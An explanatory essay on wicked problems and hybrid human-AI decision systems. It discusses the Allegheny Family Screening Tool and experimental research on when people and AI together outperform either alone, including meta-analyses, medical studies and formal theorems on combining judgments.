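# Accountability and fairness when people and AI decide together on wicked problems in organisations

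## What is a wicked problem, and what is a hybrid decision system?

A wicked problem has no agreed definition, no final test of success and no way to try out a solution without consequences, because the people affected disagree about goals as well as means. Examples include protecting children at risk and policing welfare fraud. Organisations increasingly use AI to help with such problems, usually with a person still involved. The software produces a score, a ranking or a draft, and an official, a doctor or a manager uses it. A hybrid decision system consists of the people and the AI system that contribute to one decision, and the rules for combining their contributions. The AI may be a large language model or a much simpler statistical model that turns administrative records into a number.

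Accountability means that someone must explain and justify a decision to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Fairness roughly means treating people in relevantly similar situations alike and not concentrating errors and burdens on one group without a reason its members could accept. Both are harder to achieve when the problem is wicked. Officials normally justify a decision by the goal it served, but on a wicked problem the goal is also in dispute.

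### Wicked and tame problems

The term "wicked problem" first appeared in print in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a two-page guest editorial in the journal *Management Science*. Churchman credited the term to a seminar talk by Horst Rittel, of the University of California's architecture department. Rittel wanted a name for social problems that are badly formulated, with confusing information and many clients and decision makers whose values conflict. "Wicked" refers to the way proposed solutions often turn out worse than the symptoms.

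Churchman was criticising operations research, which applies mathematical models to the running of organisations. He wrote that its practitioners tend to find a rational and feasible solution to one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager. He compared this to silencing an animal's growl while leaving it able to bite. He concluded that taming only part of a wicked problem is morally wrong, because it deceives people into thinking that something dangerous is safe.

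Churchman knew how his argument would sound to colleagues who had been taught to tackle only what is feasible. They could reply that an honest analyst tells the manager exactly which part of the problem the model covers and which part it leaves out. Churchman doubted that this was enough. After months of expensive data collection and work on a large computer program, he thought, the manager will believe that most of the problem is under control, whatever the caveats. He left open whether the duty to inform requires only a disclaimer that protects the analyst legally, or a shared understanding of what remains untamed. Churchman was writing about the computer programs of 1967, but his argument applies equally to machine-learning models.

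Rittel and the planning scholar Melvin Webber set out the standard account of wicked problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They listed ten properties of wicked problems and contrasted them with tame problems, which have an agreed goal and a solution people can recognise when they find it. The ten properties fall into five groups.

| | Wicked problem: the ten properties | Tame problem |
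|---|---|---|
| Definition | It has no definitive formulation. People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose settles what kind of remedy they look for. It is a symptom of some other problem. | The statement of the problem is clear and stays the same. |
| Stopping | No rule tells anyone when the work is finished. Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permitted moves. | The work has a definite end point. |
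| Testing | Solutions are better or worse, never true or false. There is no immediate test of a solution and no ultimate one. | A competent judge can mark an answer right or wrong. |
| Irreversibility | Every attempt counts, because there is no room for trial and error. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. | People can try a solution and drop it, and one method serves a whole class of similar problems. |
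| Responsibility | The planner has no right to be wrong, and is liable for what the plan does to people. | A wrong answer is an ordinary step on the way to a right one. |

Chess and mathematics were among their examples of tame problems, so a tame problem can be hard. A proof may take centuries to find, but mathematicians can then check whether it works.

Suppose, by contrast, that someone reports that a child comes to school dirty and hungry. People who attribute this to the parents' conduct will want an investigation, while people who attribute it to low income will want money or better housing for the family and may think an investigation would harm the family further. If social workers leave the child at home and nothing bad happens, they may have judged well or been lucky. If they take the child away, nobody will find out how the child would have done at home. A wiser policy next year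 can't undo an investigation that has already begun.

Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so it makes no sense to talk of an optimal solution to a social problem. One can accept their ten properties of wicked problems without fully accepting this strong claim. People who disagree about what equity requires may still agree that a particular decision was careless or cruel.

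Organisations add to the difficulty by dividing work among departments, setting targets for each, and judging staff by those targets. McMillan and Overall (2016), in *Wicked problems*, reviewed the main theories of organisational decision making and concluded that current models of strategic management cannot help managers with wicked problems because they assume a reasonably stable environment. They attributed the resulting failures to executives pursuing objectives with mistaken beliefs about cause and effect, relying on feedback in which good news is exaggerated and bad news is held back, and making token corrections to faulty designs. They also criticised firms for focusing more on the chain of command than on how departments' tasks depend on each other. The paper critiques theories and does not measure how often firms fail in these ways, but it helps explain the appeal of a proxy, a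 measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation cares about. A proxy gives every department a number to report, but that number can improve while the underlying problem remains unchanged.

The term "wicked" began in town planning, but writers now apply it to software development, business strategy and even space debris, and a label that broad may not be very informative. *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2018) complains that "complex" and "wicked" lack a shared meaning and often serve as catch-all terms for whatever overwhelms us. The paper separates two qualities that people conflate. A complicated system, such as a computer, has many specialised parts, arranged in levels, each fitted to its role in the whole. A complex system, such as a shoal of fish or a stream of traffic, has many similar parts whose interaction produces patterns that nobody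 designed. Wicked systems, on this account, combine both qualities. A child welfare agency seems to be a fair example, since it has specialised units and deals with thousands of interacting families, neighbours, schools and courts.

This correction is useful, but it defines wickedness by a system's structure, whereas Churchman's description emphasised conflict over values. Either can occur without the other. For example, a power grid may be too complex for its engineers to manage even though everyone agrees that the lights should stay on.

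Another weakness of the ten-item list is that it encourages a yes-or-no answer, when most real problems are wicked to some degree. Few have all ten properties in full. A child protection hotline takes similar calls every day, so its staff can learn from experience, even though each family gets only one first investigation. It makes more sense to ask which parts of a problem are wicked, and how badly, than to label the whole problem. Used loosely, the label can also serve as an excuse, because if there is no test of success, nobody can show that the agency failed. Rittel and Webber's last property rules out this excuse, since it makes planners liable for the consequences of their actions even when no formula can prove them right.

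### Four ways of combining judgments

How much of a decision a person can answer for depends on their role relative to the AI. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compared human and AI decision making on five factors: how specific the space of possible decisions is, how well people can interpret the process and its outcome, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision is made, and whether the outcome can be replicated.

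How specifically the decision space is defined matters a great deal for wicked problems. A model that ranks or scores options needs someone to specify the options and the measure in advance, and nobody can list every option for a wicked problem. Language models loosen this constraint because they can suggest options that no one had listed, though someone still has to decide what makes one suggestion better than another.

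Shrestha and colleagues used their comparison to build a framework with three structures: full delegation to the AI, sequences in which one party hands over to the other, and aggregation. A sequence can run in either order, so there are four arrangements in practice.

Under full delegation, the AI system decides each case by itself, as a payment filter does when it blocks a card. People only set the rules beforehand and answer for the results.

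When the machine goes first, it scores, ranks or filters cases, and a person then makes the final decision. By then, the machine's output has already framed the case. Most people picture this arrangement when they hear of human oversight, which means that a person watches an AI system's outputs and corrects, rejects or stops them where needed.

The order can also be reversed. A hiring panel might draw up a shortlist and let a model choose from it. The panel then controls the options but gives up the final choice.

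In aggregation, a person and a machine judge the same case separately, and a rule, such as a vote or a weighted average, combines their answers. The person's answer is one input, and whoever wrote the rule decides how much it counts. Averaging can improve accuracy because the two make different errors, which partly cancel. It assumes that both are estimating the same thing, which is safe when they forecast next month's sales but doubtful when they judge what a family deserves.

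### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reporting suspected child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, the staff who take the calls have used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county describes as the first of its kind in child welfare. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it after a public tender in 2014. Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado have since introduced similar systems.

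The tool covers only some of the calls. According to the department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county must investigate every report in the child protective services category, so the model has no bearing on those. These are allegations that appear to meet the legal definition of abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. Staff may investigate or dismiss reports in the general protective services category, which includes neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. The Associated Press (2017) reported more than 10,000 such calls in 2016. In a later article on the site of the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, the department's director, Erin Dalton, argued that nobody should have to make some 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

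Before 2016 the county had no risk assessment tool. Call screeners could look up a family's history in the county's records and were supposed to review what was relevant, but they had little time to make sense of it. According to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* methodology report (2019), they often relied heavily on the allegation itself. In a review of research on such models, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reported that screeners had sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and had dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Risk here seems to mean the model's score, so the comparison shows that screeners' decisions often differed from what the scores implied. It shows which was right only to the extent that the scores can be trusted.

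The same review describes what happens to a call now. A screener takes down the allegation and the names of the child, the alleged perpetrator and others involved. The screening unit checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any other relevant members of the household. It then looks the names up in the county's data warehouse, which combines records from many public services, including benefit payments. The screener runs the tool only when this information is complete, and the tool returns a score from 1 to 20.

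The number reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years of the call. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, for which they had about 800 items of information that would have been available at the time of the call.

What the screener sees depends on the score and the children's ages. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software presets the decision to "screen in", meaning investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the preset is "screen out". In all other cases, the screener sees the score and no preset. Supervisors may override the presets, and the department says they do so regularly. Once the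 county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it cannot influence their judgement of whether maltreatment took place.

In Shrestha and colleagues' terms, this is a machine-first sequence, but the label is slightly too simple because people act before the machine as well as after it, gathering and correcting the information that the model uses. The presets also bring the arrangement somewhat closer to delegation at both ends of the scale. A supervisor has to act to stop an investigation when a call scores 19, whereas staff have to decide for themselves when a call scores 15.

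The prediction is the tame part. The question is fixed, whether a judge orders a removal within two years, and court records supply the answer. Developers can test a model on thousands of past calls and discard versions that perform badly. But someone still had to choose what to predict. The original version predicted both removal and re-referral, meaning a further report to the hotline. The developers later dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect.

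Removal is also a proxy, because the county cares about whether children are safe and a court order measures that only indirectly. Removal depends partly on the agency's own decisions too, since a case seldom reaches a judge unless someone has first investigated it.

The decision that the score informs is much less tame. The department wanted to miss fewer children in danger, spare families intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and make screeners' use of data more consistent. Better prediction can serve all three aims up to a point. Beyond that, where the evidence leaves doubt, identifying more of the children in danger means investigating more families who have done nothing wrong, and data on past calls cannot settle how many such investigations are acceptable for each additional child found. Neglect is also a loose category that can range from inadequate housing to poor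 hygiene, and the Associated Press noted that some of these calls stem from poverty and do not necessarily point to abuse.

Some of the people affected dispute the purpose of using such a tool. In 2022, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported on seven discussion groups they had held with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers. Participants objected that predictive models widen surveillance and entrench racism, and that the money would do more good if it went to families. The department's review states that such concerns did not appear justified, and cites research in which racial gaps in screening narrowed after the tool was introduced. That response is relevant to the charge of bias but not to the objection about money, which is a disagreement about what a child welfare agency is for.

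The cut-offs belong to the wicked part of the problem. A statistician can work out how many calls score 18 or more, or 12 or less, and how many of those children a court later removed, but where to draw the line depends on which mistakes the county would rather make. The department treats the protocols as policies, and reports that they have changed over the years at the direction of its leadership, with some input from front-line staff and its own analyses. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, independent ethicists commissioned by the county, judged the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than what came before, but greater accuracy doesn't determine where the cut-offs should be.

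The county still appears to be using the tool in 2026. Its web page describes the tool in the present tense, and the department's *2025 Allegheny County Local Government Case Competition* (2026), a report on a contest for graduate students, lists it among existing systems that one team's proposed software would connect to. In December 2018, a second version of the model revised the algorithm, the data sources and the policies around it. About seven years after the launch, Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reported that critics, and possibly the US Justice Department, were worried about how the tool treats people with disabilities or mental illness.

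Over the same period the county has described the score to the public in more than one way. In its 2024 review, the county describes the model as estimating the chance that a judge will order a removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) similarly described the likelihood of a later foster care placement. But on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is the underlying concern, but the developers did not train the model to predict it. Churchman's worry about the manager who takes the tamed piece for the whole applies here, because a supervisor who believes that a high score means probable harm has less reason to override it than one who knows that it means a probable court order.

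## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

Organisations that keep a person in a hybrid decision system usually expect the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. Researchers test this by comparing the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and people who can see the AI's output on the same cases. Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct for each case. The evidence therefore comes mostly from tame tasks, such as reading scans or spotting fake reviews, and applies most directly to the parts of a wicked problem that someone has already turned into a prediction.

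Decisions that a person and an AI make together can be judged by two standards. Augmentation means the two perform better together than the person would alone. Synergy means they perform better together than the stronger of the two would alone. Augmentation is enough where law or ethics rules out letting the AI decide by itself. Where an organisation could hand the task to the AI, only synergy shows that keeping the person makes decisions more accurate. An organisation that has augmentation without synergy may still have good reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in the process.

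### What the experiments found on average

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the paper converts every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a slight correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

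On the measures the researchers chose, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with a g of -0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from -0.39 to -0.07. On the ten-point test that would be a loss of about 2.3 points, which is small by the usual conventions but unlikely to be chance. The combinations did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, so AI did help people.

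Results varied widely around this average, and the most important factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, combining them with the AI improved on people alone (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

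Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The meta-analysis did not measure that skill, so this is a hypothesis, but it would explain why the combined results are not just an average of what people and AI achieve separately. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so the results depended heavily on how well that person could choose between their own answer and the AI's.

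Results also depended on the kind of task. In deciding tasks, where people pick from a fixed set of options, combinations did worse (g = -0.27). In creating tasks, such as writing a text or producing an image, they did better (g = 0.19). The gain in creating tasks, based on only 34 results, was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. The paper's proposed explanation is that creating tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the deciding tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to reconcile the two. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

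Two popular remedies made no significant difference: showing people an explanation of the AI's output and showing them how confident the AI was.

Most of these experiments used volunteers, students or professionals on tasks the researchers had set up. The literature search ended in mid-2023, so the evidence includes little on recent language models. It is hard to say how much newer AI would change the average. It is stronger on many tasks, so more of them would fall into the category where combining people and AI reduced performance. But it can also hold a conversation and revise a draft, and the experiments hardly tested that way of working.

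### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

People learn when to trust an adviser partly by finding out when the adviser was right, but most of the experiments in the meta-analysis didn't give participants that chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the experiments in all 74 of its papers were set up. In a typical experiment, a participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer afterwards.

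Those studies reported somewhat better results. The average g for synergy was 0.12 with feedback (interval -0.28 to 0.34) and -0.17 without it (interval -0.37 to 0.00). Both intervals are wide, so neither estimate clearly differs from zero.

The contrast was sharper when people also saw explanations of the AI's output. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (g = -0.31, interval -0.48 to -0.11). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (g = 0.30), but this figure comes from only 24 results and its interval, -0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. If the pattern is real, it would account for the finding that explanations make no difference on average. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never learn which answers were wrong have no way to discount it.

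The evidence is only correlational, because none of the 74 studies deliberately gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways, such as by using tasks on which people improve quickly. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding to their analysis the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect stayed the same each time. That is reassuring but does not rule out differences that nobody recorded. In three studies with data on every answer, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time, but only when the task gave them useful signals to learn from.

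The re-analysis therefore weakens the case for reading the meta-analysis as evidence that people are simply bad partners for AI. But it offers little help to officials who never learn from their work whether they were right.

### What has to happen for a team to beat both its members

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the exact conditions for synergy on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows an injury. A doctor answers, sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Researchers can count how often each pattern occurs to see how the team gains or loses, which averages don't show.

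Suppose that whenever the doctor and the AI give the same answer, the doctor sticks with it, a condition the paper calls agreement. On those cases the team does exactly as well as the doctor alone and the AI alone, so it can do better or worse than either only where the two disagree. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be right and the other wrong.

The team's answer differs from the AI's only when the doctor disagrees with the AI and keeps their own answer. In each of these cases, the team gains one correct answer over the AI if the doctor is right and loses one if the doctor is wrong. The team therefore beats the AI only if doctors are right more often than wrong in these cases. This condition is called human correction.

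When the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor sometimes switches to the AI's answer. The team does better than the doctor alone only if these switches correct more errors than they introduce, which is called algorithmic correction.

Under agreement, synergy occurs if and only if human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. If the AI is already more accurate than the doctor, human correction alone is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the doctor.

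Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven medical datasets. In one, 12 radiologists judged knee injuries on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In another, 21 specialists judged video clips of bowel growths with help from a real AI tool.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, AI wrong, doctor kept own answer | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right, doctor kept own answer | 238 | 251 |
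| Doctor wrong, AI right, doctor switched | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong, doctor switched | 21 | 540 |
| Both wrong at first, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
| Both right at first, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right throughout | 947 | 6,464 |
| Wrong throughout | 82 | 1,126 |
| **Accuracy of doctor alone** | 76% | 77% |
| **Accuracy of AI alone** | 80% | 73% |
| **Accuracy of doctor with AI** | 77% | 80% |

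The radiologists kept their own view against the AI 440 times, and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Human correction therefore failed, leaving the team with 36 fewer correct answers than the AI. The team lost a net ten more when doctors who had started with the same answer as the AI changed it. The total net loss of 46 out of 1,548 judgments is about three percentage points, the gap between the AI's 80% accuracy and the team's 77%. Algorithmic correction did work. Switching to the AI's answer fixed 46 errors and introduced 21, so the radiologists still did slightly better with the AI than without it.

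In colorectal endoscopy, specialists working with an AI gave more correct answers than either did alone. When the specialists disagreed with the AI and kept their own view, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times, a net gain of 703 correct answers over the AI alone. When they switched to the AI's view, they corrected 827 errors and introduced 540, a net gain of 287 over the specialists alone.

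The same counts show that the two groups used advice very differently. The radiologists switched to the AI's answer only 16% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 9% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. They rarely switched, and whether the AI was right made little difference. The endoscopy specialists switched in 77% of the cases where they should have and 36% of those where they shouldn't have. They made many more harmful switches than the radiologists, but they were also much better at telling good advice from bad.

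With agreement in place, these conditions follow almost directly from the definition of synergy, and they don't explain how to make people better at resolving disagreements. But they can help an organisation decide what to count. Many organisations record how often staff override the AI by departing from its recommendation. A team with an override rate of 20% could do better than the AI or much worse, depending on how many of the overrides were right.

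### The dominance trap

Only three of the seven medical studies showed synergy, and in all three the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate by between 3 and 11 percentage points, and human correction failed in all four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a large lead for the AI can prevent the team from improving on it. They attribute this to people leaning heavily on a strong AI and no longer correcting it.

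In the four studies without synergy, doctors usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the AI, and too many of those decisions were wrong. The knee radiologists kept theirs in 440 of 507 disagreements, and doctors in the other three studies did so in roughly 70%. These counts suggest that deferring too much to the AI didn't cause the lack of synergy in these studies, though it may well happen in daily practice.

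Part of the difficulty is that a more accurate AI leaves a person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake. Suppose a doctor is right in 76% of 1,000 cases, and that the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated. If the AI is right in 80%, only the doctor is right in about 152 cases and only the AI is right in about 192. A doctor who correctly overrules the AI in all 152 can wrongly overrule it up to 151 times, and the team will still be more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 95%, only the doctor is right in 38 cases and only the AI is right in 228. The team then beats the AI only if the doctor makes at most 37 wrong overrides, about one in six of those 228 cases. Even if the doctor always chose correctly between the two answers, the team would be less than four percentage points more accurate than the AI alone.

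As AI improves at a tame task, the same habit of judgment that used to help the team can begin to harm it. Telling people to override the AI less would limit the damage, but someone who never overrides it contributes nothing to accuracy, and people tend to miss rare errors. The paper recommends steering people towards the cases where the AI is most likely to fail. It suggests that the system show how reliable each prediction is, ask people to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, or give no advice where the risk of error is high.

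Developers could also choose a different AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a panel discussion, the economist Alex Moehring argued that a slightly weaker model may add more to the team than the best-performing one if it draws on information the person has not seen. Developers who only test the AI by itself would miss this.

### Can a formula settle the disagreements?

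If people are unreliable at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, an organisation might use a formula instead, as in the aggregation that Shrestha and colleagues described. The formula could, for example, average the two estimates or follow whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula is safe in general, even with two very well-behaved forecasters.

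One theorem applies to two calibrated forecasters. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance, the event happens in 90% of those cases. Under the theorem, any fixed rule that turns the two forecasters' probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations do worse than the less accurate forecaster, unless the rule practically always follows the same forecaster.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a loan officer and a model each estimate the chance that 120 borrowers will repay.

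| Number of loans | Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

The officer and the model are both calibrated. Each gave 100 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, and 90 repaid. Each gave the other 20 a 40% chance, and 8 repaid. If each predicts repayment whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is right on 102 of the 120 loans, or 85%. Averaging their estimates gives 65% on the 20 loans where they disagree, so the combined prediction is repayment for all 20, but none of those borrowers repays. Accuracy drops to 92 loans, or 77%, which is lower than either achieves alone. Following whichever is more confident gives the same predictions and the same accuracy.

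Calibration measures how good each forecaster is overall, but not how good they are when the other disagrees. Anyone who had studied both forecasters' past records together would see that disagreement was a bad sign here and refuse all 20 loans. That would work for these borrowers, but the theorem guarantees that there are others for whom refusing whenever the two disagree would backfire.

This result is about guarantees and does not mean that averaging usually fails. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine judgments that people and AI made independently. Peng and colleagues identify independence as one way around their theorem, and learning from joint records of both parties' predictions and the outcomes as another. They also note that if one party decides by default and the other steps in only when completely sure, the team cannot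 do worse than the default party. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may no longer hold given the other party's prediction. By this standard, it would be safe to have a person correct only obvious mistakes, provided that those really are certain to be mistakes.

Combining a person's answer with an AI's also helps less when the two tend to make the same errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that combine two answers using each party's confidence. It shows that the combined answers can be more accurate than either party's own only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain threshold. Above it, most disagreements are cases where both are close to guessing, so no way of weighing their confidence can help. In a test on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had classified the same images, pairs below the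 threshold gained 4.2% on average from being combined, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The formula for the threshold is exact only in a special case where both parties are barely better than chance, so the general pattern is more useful than any particular value.

The bound covers only formulas that merge finished answers, so it does not apply when two parties discuss a case and may arrive at an answer that neither had at first. The person deciding may also know something about the case that neither probability reflects. Both are reasons to leave the final decision to a person, but they depend on how well people combine what they know with what the AI provides.

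### An experiment with radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined this with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image only, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned only from images, so it lacked the information in the history. Most of the medical conditions had no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

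By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them, so they were not ignoring it. Having the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's answer by 4%, so the radiologists had something to contribute that the AI did not.

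The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI predictions helped when the predicted chance of disease was close to zero and did harm when it was middling. They also helped when radiologists were unsure and did harm when radiologists were confident that a patient was healthy. Someone who reasoned correctly would never do worse on average with extra information, because they could always ignore it.

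Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses by two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. In the model that best fitted the data, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.26 and their own about 0.88. Correct reasoning would give each a weight of 1. This mistake alone would have wasted only part of the benefit, because a person who adjusts their judgement too little still adjusts it in the right direction.

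The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. If a radiologist suspects disease because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI reports a raised probability because of the same shadow, a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence counts the shadow twice. Double counting can push an estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates when they should have lowered them.

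The researchers then calculated who should read which X-rays, given how these radiologists behaved and what their time cost. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's predictions. For one common finding, a radiologist read about half of the cases even when a missed diagnosis was extremely serious, and usually did so without seeing the AI's predictions. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have had far more of them working with the AI.

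This makes it harder to recommend putting a prediction on an official's screen as the default design, but it does not show that the two mistakes are permanent. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, but the experiment did not test longer training or regular feedback on results. The AI was an image classifier that returned a list of probabilities, and the paper leaves open whether the findings apply to generative AI.

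### An experiment that found synergy

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed a product's stock over many periods. Participants paid for storage when they ordered too much and lost sales when they ordered too little. Deliveries could arrive late, and some never arrived. A standard operations research formula calculated a recommended order each period, and a language model could adjust it using the product description, the calendar and recent demand.

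Each participant played up to three games under different arrangements. In one, they saw only the formula's recommendation. In another, they also saw the language model's recommendation and written reasoning, and made the final decision. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and the participant could give it general guidance every four periods.

On a scale where higher means more profit, participants using only the formula scored 0.466, and the language model using the formula without a person scored 0.482. Participants who saw the model's advice and made the final decision scored 0.534. The researchers calculated a 10.2% gain over the better of the two baselines in each game. Participants who could only give guidance scored 0.464, slightly less than the model without a person.

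A group's average can exceed both the average person's score and the AI's even if no player improves on the better of their own solo score and the AI's. This would happen if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. The researchers couldn't check this directly because nobody played the same game both with and without the model. Instead, they compared the spread of scores in the two groups to work out the smallest share of players who must have gained, which was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. But the average gain per person was clearly positive in only one game. It was uncertain in another and slightly negative in the third, where the language model was especially strong.

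Participants added value by noticing sudden changes in demand, anticipating the season for a blazer and realising that an order had gone missing when the model still counted it as on its way. The language model was good at the same kinds of reasoning but made different mistakes, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that what matters is how far errors overlap.

The setting favoured synergy. Participants saw actual demand after every period, feedback that most experiments in the meta-analysis lacked. They and the AI were also about equally good, which leaves the most room for each to correct the other. The "human alone" baseline already included a formula, so the result concerns adding a language model to a partly automated system. The paper tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, and stronger models have appeared since. It is unknown whether people would still add 10% to the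 stronger models' results, and the game in which the AI did best gives some reason to doubt it.

### Synergy as a target

Results vary so much with the task, the people and the AI that an organisation can't infer from published averages how its own system performs. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro warned that many organisations overestimate how effective their existing systems are, and recommended randomised trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such trials become harder to arrange once staff are used to having the AI, because some of them must work without it.

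Even a well-run trial would measure synergy only on past cases with known answers, a limit that Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. An official cannot tell from past synergy whether to trust the AI on the current case, and the synergy may disappear when the developer updates the model or the staff change. Synergy is also purely relative, so two poor judges can achieve it and still judge poorly together. The usual measure ignores the size of the gain and the time, training and attention it requires, so a tiny improvement counts even if it doubles the length of every decision. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that past synergy is one piece of evidence, among others, that a way of working is reliable. Researchers also compute synergy over a whole set of cases, so errors can rise for one group of people even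 when there is an overall gain.

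## Does this evidence apply when there is no agreed right answer?

To measure synergy, researchers need to know which answers were correct. On a wicked problem, they can know this for at most part of the work. Allegheny County can check how often its model correctly predicts a court order, but no record shows whether it was right to investigate a family that one screener considers neglectful and another considers merely poor. Supporters of hybrid systems think people and AI can help each other most on problems like this. Critics reply that an AI system can help only after someone has replaced the wicked problem with a tame one.

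### The case for hybrid systems

The information scientist Mohammad Jarrahi made an early case for people and AI deciding together in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2018). He distinguished three things that make an organisation's decisions hard: complexity, where there is more information than a person can process; uncertainty, where information is missing; and equivocality, where people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways. Jarrahi argued that AI copes better with complexity, while people handle uncertainty and equivocality better because they can draw on intuition and experience, negotiate, and win support for a decision. A wicked problem usually involves all three, so by this reasoning neither people nor AI should tackle it alone.

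AI may also widen the search for solutions. Organisations tend to look for answers close to what they already do, so they can miss good ones. In *Combining Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Raisch and Fomina (2025) compared three kinds of hybrid search with people solving problems alone. They argue that an AI searching autonomously produces solutions further from existing practice, that people and AI working in sequence produce solutions closer to it, and that constant interaction between them produces more new combinations of existing ideas. Together, the three produce a wider range of solutions than people would alone.

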